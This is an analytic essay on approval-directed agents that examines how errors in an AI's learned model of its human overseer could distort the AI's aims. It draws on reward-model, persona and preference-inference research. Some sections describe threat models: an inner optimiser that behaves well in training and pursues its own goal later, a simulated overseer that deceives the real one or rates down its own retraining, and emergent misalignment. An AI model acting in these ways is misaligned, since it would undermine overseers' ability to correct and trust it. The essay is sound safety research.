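# Imperfect simulations of a human overseer and how their aims can go wrong

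## Approval-directed agents and their predictions of an overseer

An approval-directed agent is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system that predicts how highly a particular human, the overseer, would rate each possible action after long thought, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does this without asking the overseer. The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to build capable systems that do what people want. It was proposed as an alternative to giving a machine a goal to pursue by whatever means work.

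Everything such an agent does depends on its approval predictor, the learned part that estimates the overseer's ratings. The predictor might use rough rules about what the overseer likes, or it might carry out some of the overseer's thinking step by step. In the second case, it would contain a simulated reasoner, a process that weighs considerations and reaches a verdict in the overseer's place. This model of the overseer would be built from limited evidence and would have errors. The subject here is how those errors could affect the reasoner's aims, meaning whatever its choices consistently favour, including in cases outside the evidence.

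### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, set out the design with two characters. Arthur is the agent and Hugh is the overseer. For every action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", and then takes the action that comes out highest. If $R(a)$ is the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would settle on for action $a$, Arthur chooses

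$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[R(a)],$$

where the expectation covers Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say. A goal-directed agent would have the value of the action's consequences in place of $R(a)$.

In chess, a goal-directed program plays the moves that win, while Arthur plays the moves that Hugh believes are good after thinking about them. An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected the design to be easier to define than a goal and less sensitive to mistakes in the definition.

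Arthur maximises the expected rating from Hugh, so his choices depend on how Hugh grades as well as on what Hugh prefers. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano suggests that Hugh reward the action that was best given what Arthur could know, or punish a fall heavily and needless caution only a little, and preferably do both. Suppose Hugh gives a fall 0, a safe crossing 1, a needless detour 0.995 and a detour round a failing bridge 1. The detour then has an expected rating of about 0.995, against 0.99 for the bridge, so Arthur takes the detour. Hugh's preferences are the same under both schemes, so a predictor that got them exactly right but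 got his grading habits wrong could still send Arthur over the bridge.

### Why the deliberation is hypothetical

Most of the time, Hugh's ratings are only imagined, which gives the design most of its practical appeal. One Hugh can oversee a great many Arthurs at once. The imagined Hugh can spend far longer on a decision than the real one could, with powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate much smaller decisions, such as a chess program's choice of which line of play to explore next, rather than its final move. If Arthur makes billions of small choices a second, the imagined Hugh can spend hours on each one, and Christiano argues that the whole system could then be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur could also advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer.

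Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, gives a rough estimate of how many evaluations an approval-directed agent would need. Byrnes doubts the training methods that Christiano later built around the idea of such agents, but wants to keep the idea itself. A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and an AI that did a useful amount of work would need billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also be in the terms of the AI's own internal model of the world, which a human might be unable to read. No human overseer could do this job, so it has to go to what Byrnes calls a "learned substitute". One of the unsolved problems Byrnes lists is what happens when the substitute and the real person disagree.

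Christiano considered several ways Arthur could learn what Hugh would say. In the easy case, Arthur has a system that answers questions in plain language. For each action, Arthur asks it what rating Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The time is limited to hours rather than centuries partly because very long thought might change what Hugh cares about. In a harder case, Arthur has only a record of its own observations and of the ratings Hugh has occasionally entered, and it must use these examples to predict his rating of the current action. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and would not have used it where the stakes were high. Language models have since blurred the two cases, because they learn from examples but people can also ask them the question in plain language.

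Either way, the design depends on predicting Hugh's considered judgement, for which there is little evidence. Hugh can supply many quick ratings but few that he has thought about for several hours, so the predictor has to extrapolate beyond most of what it has seen him do.

### Two ways to predict one rating

Suppose Hugh runs a small charity and Arthur looks after its computer accounts. At two in the morning, a stranger logs in with Hugh's password. Arthur could change the password at once. This would lock out the stranger, but it would also lock out Hugh until he wakes up and finds the recovery code in his desk.

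One kind of predictor relies on a regularity learned from Hugh's past ratings: he disapproves of actions that take control away from him. Changing his password would do that, so the predictor predicts a rating of 0.1. The calculation is short, and no part of it resembles Hugh thinking.

Another kind of prediction follows Hugh's reasoning step by step. Hugh would first be annoyed to find that he could not get into his own account. He would ask why and learn about the stranger. He would weigh a few hours without email against the safety of the donors' bank details, and he would check whether he could undo the change and find that he could. Then he would wonder why Arthur had not phoned him, and lower his rating for that. The predicted rating is 0.8.

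On an ordinary night with no intruder, the two predictors would agree. They disagree here because the step-by-step simulation uses facts that the rule can't take into account. The simulation can also go wrong in more ways. If it makes Hugh care slightly too little about being asked first, it may return 0.8 when the real Hugh, after the same hours of thought, would have said 0.4. Unlike a wrong number from a faulty rule, that 0.8 would be the considered opinion of someone slightly different from Hugh, and it may come with good reasons.

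Christiano's design does not specify which kind of predictor Arthur has. A trained system may well combine them, using rules for easy cases and longer computations for the rest.

Byrnes gives a human example of the longer kind. Alex takes pride in being honest because he admires a man named Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could probably trick Hugh into thinking well of him, but the plan repels him as soon as he considers it, because the Hugh he imagines would be appalled, even if the real Hugh would never find out. The imagined Hugh is thus part of how Alex evaluates plans. Byrnes adds in a footnote that what matters is what Alex *believes* Hugh values, not what Hugh actually values. Similarly, a simulated reasoner inside Arthur would steer Arthur's choices whether or not the simulation was accurate. Byrnes takes the example to show that a capable mind can work this way, but says that no safe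 design for AI follows from it yet.

### Imitating a human who thinks first

Approval-direction is closely related to imitation learning, which trains a system to produce what a human would produce in the same situation. Arthur behaves much like an imitation of an unusual human who deliberates for hours before every choice, however small. Unlike an imitator, which must be able to do what Hugh would do, Arthur can take an action that Hugh would never have thought of, as long as Hugh would rate it highly on seeing it.

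In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano argues that approval suits weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the person who rates them, while mimicry suits systems strong enough to pass for human. Real systems are strong in some respects and weak in others, so he proposes a game that falls between the two methods. An AI, Arthur, and a human, Hugh, both attempt a task, and a second AI, Eva, guesses which of them made each attempt. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, while Hugh tries to pass for Arthur without failing at the task, which pushes Hugh towards methods that Arthur can copy. On this account, Arthur is enough like Hugh when Eva can no longer tell them apart.

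Eva compares finished work, though, and two reasoners can hand in the same work for different reasons. It helps to split fidelity, the closeness of the simulated reasoner to the overseer, into two quantities. Verdict fidelity is agreement in the ratings. If $\hat{R}(q)$ is the predicted rating for case $q$, and $D$ is some collection of cases, the average gap

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\,\bigl|\hat{R}(q) - R(q)\bigr|$$

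measures how far the verdicts fall short, and it measures this for $D$ only. A small gap on everyday cases puts no limit on the gap elsewhere. Process fidelity is agreement in the steps: which considerations come up, how much each one weighs, and what gets dropped. It is harder to define and much harder to measure. It matters because a reasoner that reaches Hugh's verdicts in Hugh's way has some claim to keep reaching them in new cases, and one that reaches them some other way has less.

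### What serves as an approval predictor now

Reward models are the existing systems most similar to Arthur's predictor. A reward model scores a response to a request. Developers usually fit it to human choices between pairs of responses, then train a language model to produce responses that score well. Older reward models give a score without written reasoning. Many newer ones, called generative reward models or model judges, are language models that write out their judgement, often with reasoning before the verdict. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines a quick scoring mode and a slow reasoning mode in one model, and describes generative reward models as approximating human decision-making through explicit criteria and reasoning. The contrast between direct scoring and written reasoning is close to the contrast between the two predictors of Hugh, although a written chain of reasons need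 not follow the steps a real person would take.

In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes a list of criteria for the request, and a judge marks each criterion $k$ as met or unmet ($a_k = 1$ or $0$) with a short rationale. The score is the weighted average $\sum_k w_k a_k / \sum_k w_k$. Other judges have less structure and just follow instructions. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, which tells a language model to act as an expert evaluator, score a response from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity, relevance and safety, and explain the score in two to four sentences. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses a judge that can run small programs to check a response. It scores several candidates with this judge and selects the best, which is a small-scale version of Arthur's procedure.

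These systems are still only partial analogues. They mostly grade finished answers, and they take far less time than Hugh's few hours. They also usually have no specific overseer like Hugh to predict. The expert evaluator in the prompt is generic, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) takes the judge's target scores from the median of several other AI models. That judge's training also checks only the output fields that a program can verify, not the free-form reasoning, so process fidelity is not part of the training.

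*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that output only "A" or "B" for a pair of stories with judges that reasoned first. The reference was a larger model trained to predict which stories Reddit users voted up, and it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges matched the reference more often at every size. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the answer-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched settings, according to the reference. In one pairing, the writer trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961 Elo, a chess-style rating, while the writer trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. This is limited evidence against reasoning judges, because the two kinds of judge were trained differently,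 the reference was itself an answer-only model, and a smaller follow-up with a different reference was inconclusive. The result does show that a predictor's agreement with its reference on a fixed set of cases can be a poor guide to how well it holds up when another system is optimising against it.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) probably has the best measurement of process fidelity so far. The researchers took expert preferences between pairs of responses, broke the experts' written explanations into separate reasons, and had 19 recent models list their own reasons before choosing. A model's score is the share of the human reasons that it also gave, with each of its reasons matching at most one human reason. One request was for short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred the second response and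 gave four reasons, among them that the first response ran over the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response too. o3 counted the characters, noticed the missing name, and matched three of the four reasons. o3-mini matched none of them, citing instead the emojis and the second response's own statement that it was under 100 characters.

Across the whole set, even the best models recovered only about 0.4 of the human reasons. Rewarding only correct verdicts lowered the score during training, while also rewarding matching reasons raised it from 25% to 37%. The score compares stated reasons, which may not be what settled the verdict for either the model or the person. Two careful human experts would probably also score below 1 against each other. Wang and colleagues call a right verdict for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a phrase that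 alignment researchers usually use for a system that behaves well in training in order to pursue other aims later. o3-mini's preference for emojis looks more like an ordinary shortcut. Still, the case is a clear example of two judges that counting correct verdicts could not tell apart, but that would disagree once a response falsely claimed to obey a limit.

If a full simulated reasoner replaces o3-mini, the central question is whose aims it has. Its builders fitted it to Hugh, but the fitting rewarded agreement only on cases where Hugh's ratings were available. The reasoner might care slightly less than Hugh does about being asked first, and none of his ratings might have depended on that difference. It would then have an aim that differs from Hugh's and that nobody chose, and Arthur would act on that aim when the stranger logs in.

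## When a predictor contains a reasoner, and what that reasoner can affect

Arthur can act on a slightly wrong copy of Hugh's aims only if his predictor contains such a copy. Training rewards accurate ratings and keeps whatever computation produces them, so a simulation of Hugh should appear only where it predicts better than methods that need less computation. Whether it does depends partly on how much reasoning the human decision takes, which ranges from almost none to a lot.

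### Planning and shortcuts

The argument that prediction leads to simulation starts from decisions with many interacting parts. A list of rules covering every combination would be enormous, while a procedure that works through the decision covers them all. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a language model, which learns to predict how a text continues. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, the model needs to have learned how to multiply. The paper makes a similar point about a story in which David must decide whether to recommend his former colleague Linda for a job he secretly wants. A good continuation depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

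Game-playing networks show that training can produce planning that nobody programmed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarises two cases. In one, researchers found that the chess network Leela Chess Zero represents good moves up to three turns ahead, counting each player's move as a turn. In the other, a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, was found to encode the sequence of pushes it needs. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and uses "search" only for generating several possible plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. A network could therefore have a plan without having compared it with any others, so a stored sequence doesn't show that the network searches. These networks also learned to play well, which is a different task from predicting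 a person.

There is good evidence that predictors of people can rely on shortcuts. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a system that predicts the moves human players make. A network that only imitates got 55.7% of moves right. Although chess players look ahead, adding an explicit search through possible lines of play raised this only to 55.9%.

Two explanations of this are compatible with simulation. The imitating network may already have learned some look-ahead, as Leela did, which made extra search redundant. Or the players may not have looked far ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) supports the second explanation, at least for beginners. Participants watched part of one match of an unfamiliar game and predicted the next moves. Their predictions were about as good as those of a computer model that simulates play quickly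 and shallowly. If human planning is often this shallow, a faithful simulation of it would take little compute and be hard to distinguish from a shortcut.

Hugh's few hours of thought are harder to predict than a chess move. His verdict may depend on something he works out in the second hour, which no rule based on his quick ratings would capture. But many of Arthur's decisions would be routine. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano points out that even a fairly weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him candy. If the predictor uses shortcuts like this one wherever they work, the simulated reasoner will matter most where Hugh has supplied the fewest ratings to check it against.

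Pages of plausible deliberation would not show whether the predictor uses that deliberation to produce its rating. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) used the written reasoning of language models playing a game to reconstruct the tree of moves and replies the models had considered. The researchers then tried to predict each chosen move from the whole tree, from a short-sighted version of it, and without the tree. They concluded that the models do not act on the deeper search they write down. A predictor could likewise print three hours of thoughts in Hugh's style but produce its rating by a much shorter process.

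*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour, from associative theory of mind, which only maps cues about mental states to behaviour. An associative predictor might learn that people who sound annoyed give low ratings, but it could not work out that Hugh's annoyance will pass once he learns about the stranger.

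### Optimisers upstream and downstream of the imitation

An optimiser is a process that compares options by how well they serve some end and picks the best. Hugh does this when he thinks, so a detailed imitation of Hugh does it too. This optimiser is *downstream* of the imitation because it exists as a result of the predictor imitating Hugh, and its ends are Hugh's, apart from errors in the imitation. An optimiser can also be *upstream*, meaning that it produces the imitation of Hugh as its output. Training produced this kind of optimiser because pursuing accurate predictions is a good way to make them.

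In the charity example, a downstream optimiser compares locking the account with phoning Hugh to find which is better for the donors. An upstream optimiser chooses which of Hugh's likely thoughts to compute first to get a better estimate. A faulty downstream optimiser resembles a person with slightly different concerns, but a faulty upstream optimiser need not resemble a person at all.

In 2014, Christiano noted that Arthur might perform a calculation because it will help him predict Hugh's ratings, which would give Arthur an internal goal. He proposed making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur performs the calculation because Hugh would approve. Predicting approval itself takes computation, so this can't continue indefinitely, and at the lowest level the program just follows instructions or simple learned habits. Christiano thought the most important open question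 about the design was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way, without internal goals.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer several arguments that an optimiser inside an imitator could take over. One argument, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), is that an upstream optimiser that directs the predictor's attention in pursuit of accuracy might conclude that controlling humanity's resources would help. They reply that the optimiser's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. A model in which those choices affect only that computation explains everything the optimiser has experienced, and is simpler than a model that adds effects on the rest of the world. The reply is somewhat weaker for Arthur, because his later observations record what followed from his earlier ratings. Still, an optimiser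 concerned only with the current prediction would have no use for that information.

In another argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), an optimiser with its own long-term goal imitates well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its goal later. Cohen and Hutter answer that the network must contain an accurate imitator anyway. During training, the optimiser would do nothing useful except approve the imitator's output. A constant "yes" could do this equally well, so training should gradually remove the optimiser. They acknowledge that this reply depends on how the network is built and is not conclusive.

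There is also an argument that stronger predictors will contain upstream optimisers. A description of a human brain is very long. A compact optimiser that worked out how people think from general facts about them might have a shorter description, and training may favour shorter descriptions. But such an optimiser might need a lot of computation for each prediction, and a network has only a limited amount. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger.

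In early language models, reasoning seemed to be mostly downstream of predicting human text, since the easiest way to get them to solve a problem was to have them continue text in which a person solved it. This is weaker evidence about current models, because developers now also train them by rewarding correct answers, even if a person would have reached those answers differently. Marks and colleagues note that networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from such rewards without any human examples. They still expect training to reuse a language model's existing ability to simulate people, because that is easier than building a new kind of agent from scratch, but they are unsure whether this will last as training on rewards grows.

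### How language models represent their characters

The best available evidence for the downstream kind comes from language models that write characters. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compare a language model to an author who must track what each character wants and believes. Later training refines one character, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. If this is right, a simulated Hugh would be another character.

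Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested part of this directly. They let a language model choose which of two tasks to do, over many pairs, and used the choices to score how strongly it preferred each task. They fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to predict these scores. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

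The researchers fitted the probe to the default Assistant, then applied it after telling Gemma to play an evil character. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 points below matched harmless ones under the Assistant, but 1.15 points above them under the evil character. A similar probe on a separate text-reading model, given the same text, did not show this reversal. The difference therefore probably reflects how Gemma evaluated the tasks as that character, not just the change in wording.

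The same internal direction also affected choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the model's activity on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. Averaged over six characters, the model chose a given task about 95% of the time when they steered toward it and about 5% when they steered away from it. They found no clear sign of a single agent whose preferences underlay all the characters, which fits the downstream picture.

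However, the probe predicted the evil character's own preferences only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24. Steering did not have the same effect on the larger Qwen model, and the probe did not transfer between Qwen's default Assistant and a version trained to be sadistic. Larger models may keep their characters' preferences more separate.

Traces of a character's beliefs and emotions have also been found inside language models. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) studied how models answer questions about what a story character believes. The researchers moved internal activity from one story to another and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion separately.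 The model reuses both representations for any pair of speakers, including those called only "Person 1" and "Person 2".

Those representations are short-lived and follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers could not find one that tracked a character's emotional state throughout. A detector they built for this purpose did well on their own test dialogues, but in ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content. The researchers suggest that the model may instead look up the emotional state in the earlier text when needed.

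Goals seem to work in a similar way, at least in coding. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (*Goal Encoding in LLMs*, 2026) gave a coding model lists of two to four steps to program. They found 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, whose output encoded the next step before the model began writing it. They could turn this encoding into a correct description of the step more than 90% of the time, three words or symbols before the step began. When they moved the encoding into a program in a different language, the model usually carried out the same step there.

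As it worked, the model kept re-reading the task and comparing it with the code written so far to work out what remained, rather than relying on a stored goal. When the researchers changed what a larger set of these heads read from the task description, the model switched to the substituted step about 94% of the time. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also decoded multi-move plans from an agent in a grid world. After the agent reasoned in writing, its internal activity focused more narrowly on the next move.

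Both studies are about a model's own tasks, so they don't show that it represents a character as pursuing a goal over many steps. The evidence that models represent character-specific preferences is much better than the evidence for this. If a simulated Hugh pursued goals the way the coding model does, his aims would depend partly on the text of his own deliberation, and a misleading early sentence could affect every later step.

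Characters can also influence one another. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message announcing a coin flip. Heads meant the Assistant would solve a probability problem, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water. In one version, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the same model before assistant training usually gave the two outcomes close to even odds. If Arthur's predictor were an assistant model, some of the Assistant's preferences might affect its version of Hugh.

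### From the verdict to the action

A simulated reasoner inside Arthur affects the world through a short chain. It reaches a verdict, the verdict becomes part of a predicted rating, and Arthur takes the action with the highest rating. How much influence the reasoner has depends on how much of the rating comes from it. Suppose the predictor combines the simulated verdict $s(a)$ with an estimate $r(a)$ from learned rules, and gives the simulation a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

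$$\hat{R}(a) = w\,s(a) + (1-w)\,r(a).$$

When the stranger logs in, Arthur can change Hugh's password or leave it alone and phone him. The simulation gives 0.8 for changing the password and 0.65 for phoning. The rules give 0.1 and 0.7. Arthur changes the password only if

$$0.8w + 0.1(1-w) > 0.65w + 0.7(1-w),$$

which requires $w > 0.8$. At an equal weighting he phones. If the real Hugh would have given 0.4 for changing the password and 0.6 for phoning, the simulation's error does no harm until the predictor relies on it almost completely.

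The simulated Hugh's errors affect Arthur's choices only if they differ between actions. Rating every action 0.2 too high would leave the choices unchanged, but overrating only actions taken without asking would lead Arthur to choose such an action wherever it would otherwise have been a close second.

The reasoner can't propose an action that Arthur hasn't considered, or carry one out itself. But it would have more influence under Christiano's plan for approval-directed internal decisions, because the same simulated Hugh would also judge which options Arthur looks at and which calculations he runs. If the simulated Hugh were slightly indifferent to being asked, "phone Hugh" might never come up for a rating.

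### The rational subroutine

Cohen and Hutter attribute to Yudkowsky (2023) an argument that even a faithful imitation is dangerous. They set it out in two steps:

1. If an imitator can simulate people reasoning from ends to means, the ability to reason that way exists somewhere inside it.
2. That subroutine will probably discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, so it will.

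The Yudkowsky post that Cohen and Hutter cite states only the first step, which is close to the premise examined above. Which step they reject depends on the kind of reasoning involved. People reason from ends to means somewhat lazily, and don't try to secure every resource in the universe first. An imitator may well need to simulate that kind of reasoning, but the second step does not follow from it. A perfect planner might seek control over humans, but Cohen and Hutter see no reason why predicting people would require simulating one, so the first step is then in doubt.

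They also say the argument fails to distinguish producing a plan from carrying it out. A planning routine takes as inputs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what the actions do. Given the goal of manufacturing computers, it might return a series of keystrokes that send emails and make payments, but no computers get made unless something presses the keys. Inside an imitator, the plan is only stored in memory as part of a prediction of what a person would do. Cohen and Hutter consider an exception. If the routine's available actions were writing values into that same memory, producing the plan would also carry it out. But they argue that imitating human planning would never call for those inputs, because people don't plan in terms of the imitator's memory.

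Arthur's design partly supplies the missing connection, because the reasoner's output is a rating and a high enough rating makes Arthur act. If the simulated Hugh cares slightly too little about being asked, his honest answers can affect what Arthur does without any plan on his part, so the separation between planning and acting gives no protection.

The reply is stronger against a reasoner that chooses its ratings strategically. Such a reasoner would need to know that its ratings control Arthur, and to treat them as its available actions. Cohen and Hutter think that simulating a person would not normally involve this knowledge, but simulating Hugh might, because the real Hugh knows that Arthur acts on predictions of his ratings. An accurate simulation of Hugh considering how good one of Arthur's actions would be should include that knowledge. The simulated Hugh could easily reason that a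 low rating will stop the action, and that a low rating for "let Hugh retrain me tonight" will delay the retraining. An overseer would ordinarily think this way, so these thoughts would not show that the simulation had failed.

Cohen and Hutter's point about human-quality reasoning still applies, and a faithful copy of Hugh would be no more likely to scheme than Hugh. But their broader case for safety only partly applies to Arthur. They argue that an imitator that gained total control over humanity would be an obviously bad imitation, because no human has ever done so. In Arthur's case, only the ratings have to look human. The actions can come from a much more capable search, which may find ones no human would have thought of. An error in the ratings could therefore let through an action that an imitator of Hugh would be very unlikely to take. Besides, Cohen and Hutter are concerned with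 human extinction, so an imitation could pass their test and still serve Hugh badly.

### The wrong overseer

Christiano considered what would happen if Hugh specified the wrong overseer by mistake. A rational overseer who was not Hugh would have reason to approve only actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice the problem, fix it and end that overseer's influence. Arthur would then be deceiving Hugh on behalf of somebody else. But Christiano did not think this was a big problem. He wrote that a failed attempt to specify Hugh probably wouldn't produce a different intelligence at Hugh's level, and would "probably fail innocuously".

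The warning about deception assumes that the reasoner can predict what Hugh will find suspicious and cares about what happens after the present verdict. It also assumes the reasoner knows that its ratings steer Arthur, that Hugh could replace it, and that its aims differ from Hugh's. A simulated reasoner that thinks it is Hugh doesn't know that their aims differ, so it has no reason to hide anything from him.

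The reassurance assumes that mistakes damage competence along with aims. Christiano's example is an apathetic Hugh who evaluates actions superficially. The resulting Arthur would be lackadaisical rather than malicious, and Hugh would soon notice, unless he had approved of actions that hid the problem. But apathy mostly affects how much effort goes into a rating, so the example is weak evidence about a reasoner that works just as hard as Hugh for slightly different ends.

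Language models give examples of both sorts of failure. Marks and colleagues describe an incompetent, easily spotted one, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly works out that 3 + 5 = 8, answers that this is wrong, and then corrects itself. They also discuss emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. On their account, the training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character, and the model shifts towards a more malicious character that is still fluent and capable. Those examples were deliberately bad, and ordinary errors in fitting Hugh would probably be much milder. Still, the result makes Christiano's reassurance less convincing for predictors built from language models, which already contain many competent characters other than Hugh.

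The most likely bad case therefore falls between the two remarks, with a reasoner that is about as capable as Hugh and has slightly different aims, but believes it is Hugh. It would act on its aims openly. Hugh would catch the differences he could see and judge, such as being locked out when he wakes up. He would be much less likely to catch differences in the billions of small internal choices he never looks at. The simulated Hugh might also dismiss the real Hugh's objections because it had thought for three hours and he had thought for only thirty seconds. A faithful copy of Hugh could do this too, which makes an unfaithful one harder to spot.

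As a safeguard, Christiano proposed that in high-stakes situations Hugh should sometimes approve of Arthur consulting him even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also ask when he is wrong about what Hugh wants. This protects against many errors, but it depends on the simulated Hugh caring enough about being consulted.

The reasoners discussed so far began as attempts to model Hugh, but Christiano also raised a stranger possibility, that the simplest explanation of Hugh's ratings might be a program that doesn't model a human and reproduces the ratings in order to influence Arthur later. Cohen and Hutter discuss a version in which intelligent beings in some other world broadcast imitations of our data, hoping that a predictor will take them seriously and follow their occasional deliberate "mistakes". They reply that the beings would have to choose which world to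 imitate, and that a predictor could use the same method of choosing without including the beings, which is a simpler explanation. Whether or not that reply succeeds, this danger differs from that of a flawed simulation of Hugh, which starts from his aims and can be brought closer to them with more evidence about him. The program never had Hugh's aims and could match every rating he has given, so a closer fit to those ratings would not remove the danger.

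## Different aims that fit the same judgements

Suppose Hugh gives a low rating to any action that would lock him out of his account overnight. He may care a great deal about being asked first, or he may care only a little but wrongly expect the lockout to last a week. Both explanations fit the low rating, but they would lead to different ratings once Hugh learned how long the lockout lasts. A predictor that had learned the wrong explanation would then predict his rating incorrectly.

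More ratings would rule out some explanations but not all. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that even if an observer knows what a person would do in every situation, the observer cannot work out what the person wants from that alone.

### A planner and a reward

Mindermann and Armstrong divide a person into two parts. A reward function $R$ gives a number to every action in every situation, and represents what the person wants. A planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The planner contains all the person's skill at getting what they want, along with their biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. If the person's actual policy is $\pi$, any pair with

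$$p(R) = \pi$$

is a possible explanation of that person.

Any reward function $R$ can be paired with a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given, so behaviour alone rules out no aims. Not knowing a person's aims could also lead an assistant to do badly by that person. Whatever the assistant does on the person's behalf, some reward function makes its shortfall from the best possible result at least half as large as the worst shortfall any assistant could have.

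A planner that ignores its reward function is a strange way to describe a person. The paper's main result is that Occam's razor doesn't rule out such descriptions, although preferring the simplest explanation that fits is the usual way to do so.

### Four simple explanations of Hugh

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. In Hugh's case, four rivals to his real planner and reward would be:

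| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What it implies about Hugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Always returns $\pi$ | Zero for everything | He wants nothing |
| Perfect success | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 otherwise | He wants exactly what he does |
| Perfect failure | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 otherwise | He wants to do anything else |
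| Reversal | His real planner, run on the negative of its input | The negative of his real reward | He wants the opposite of his real aims and pursues it backwards |

All four match Hugh's behaviour exactly. To see why habit, perfect success and perfect failure are simple, start from any pair that fits him. Running $p$ on $R$ gives $\pi$, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for $\pi$. A few lines of code also turn $\pi$ into any of these three rivals. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program, then

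$$K(\text{rival}) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2.$$

The constants are small in any ordinary programming language, although someone could invent a language in which they are large. These three rivals are therefore about as simple as an explanation of Hugh can be. Reversal only adds two minus signs to the true explanation, so it is almost exactly as simple.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is considerably more complex than the simplest ones, because it would have to give the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which decisions are rational, so a reasonable explanation includes choices that the behaviour does not settle. The conjecture is plausible,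 but nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely enough to prove it. The result about reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, and is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to tell Hugh's aims from their opposite.

Observers therefore need assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Observers can't learn these from behaviour alone, however much of it they see. People routinely judge each other's aims and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

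Language models seem to have learned many human preferences from what people write. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls once worrying that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a carefully built house of cards. Today, Google's Gemini can predict that the owner probably cares about the cards. Dragan is now concerned with how to get such knowledge out of the model and into the target that training optimises. One model, asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy, answered no when it had to explain itself and yes when it had to answer in one word.

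### Predictors that never separate the two

Arthur's predictor outputs ratings and may never represent a planner and a reward separately. If it only has to reproduce Hugh's policy, it doesn't need to choose between the explanations in the table. Skalse and Abate (2024) make the same distinction in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, where inferred preferences need to be the true ones if they are used to learn a person's goals, but not if they are used only to imitate the person.

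Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem would therefore be harmless if the predictor knew what Hugh would say about every action after hours of real thought, but it mostly has to extrapolate from his quick ratings. To do so, it must improve Hugh's planner while keeping his reward fixed, so it matters which parts of his behaviour it attributes to the planner and which to the reward. Under reversal, correcting the planner would produce someone who competently pursues the opposite of Hugh's aims.

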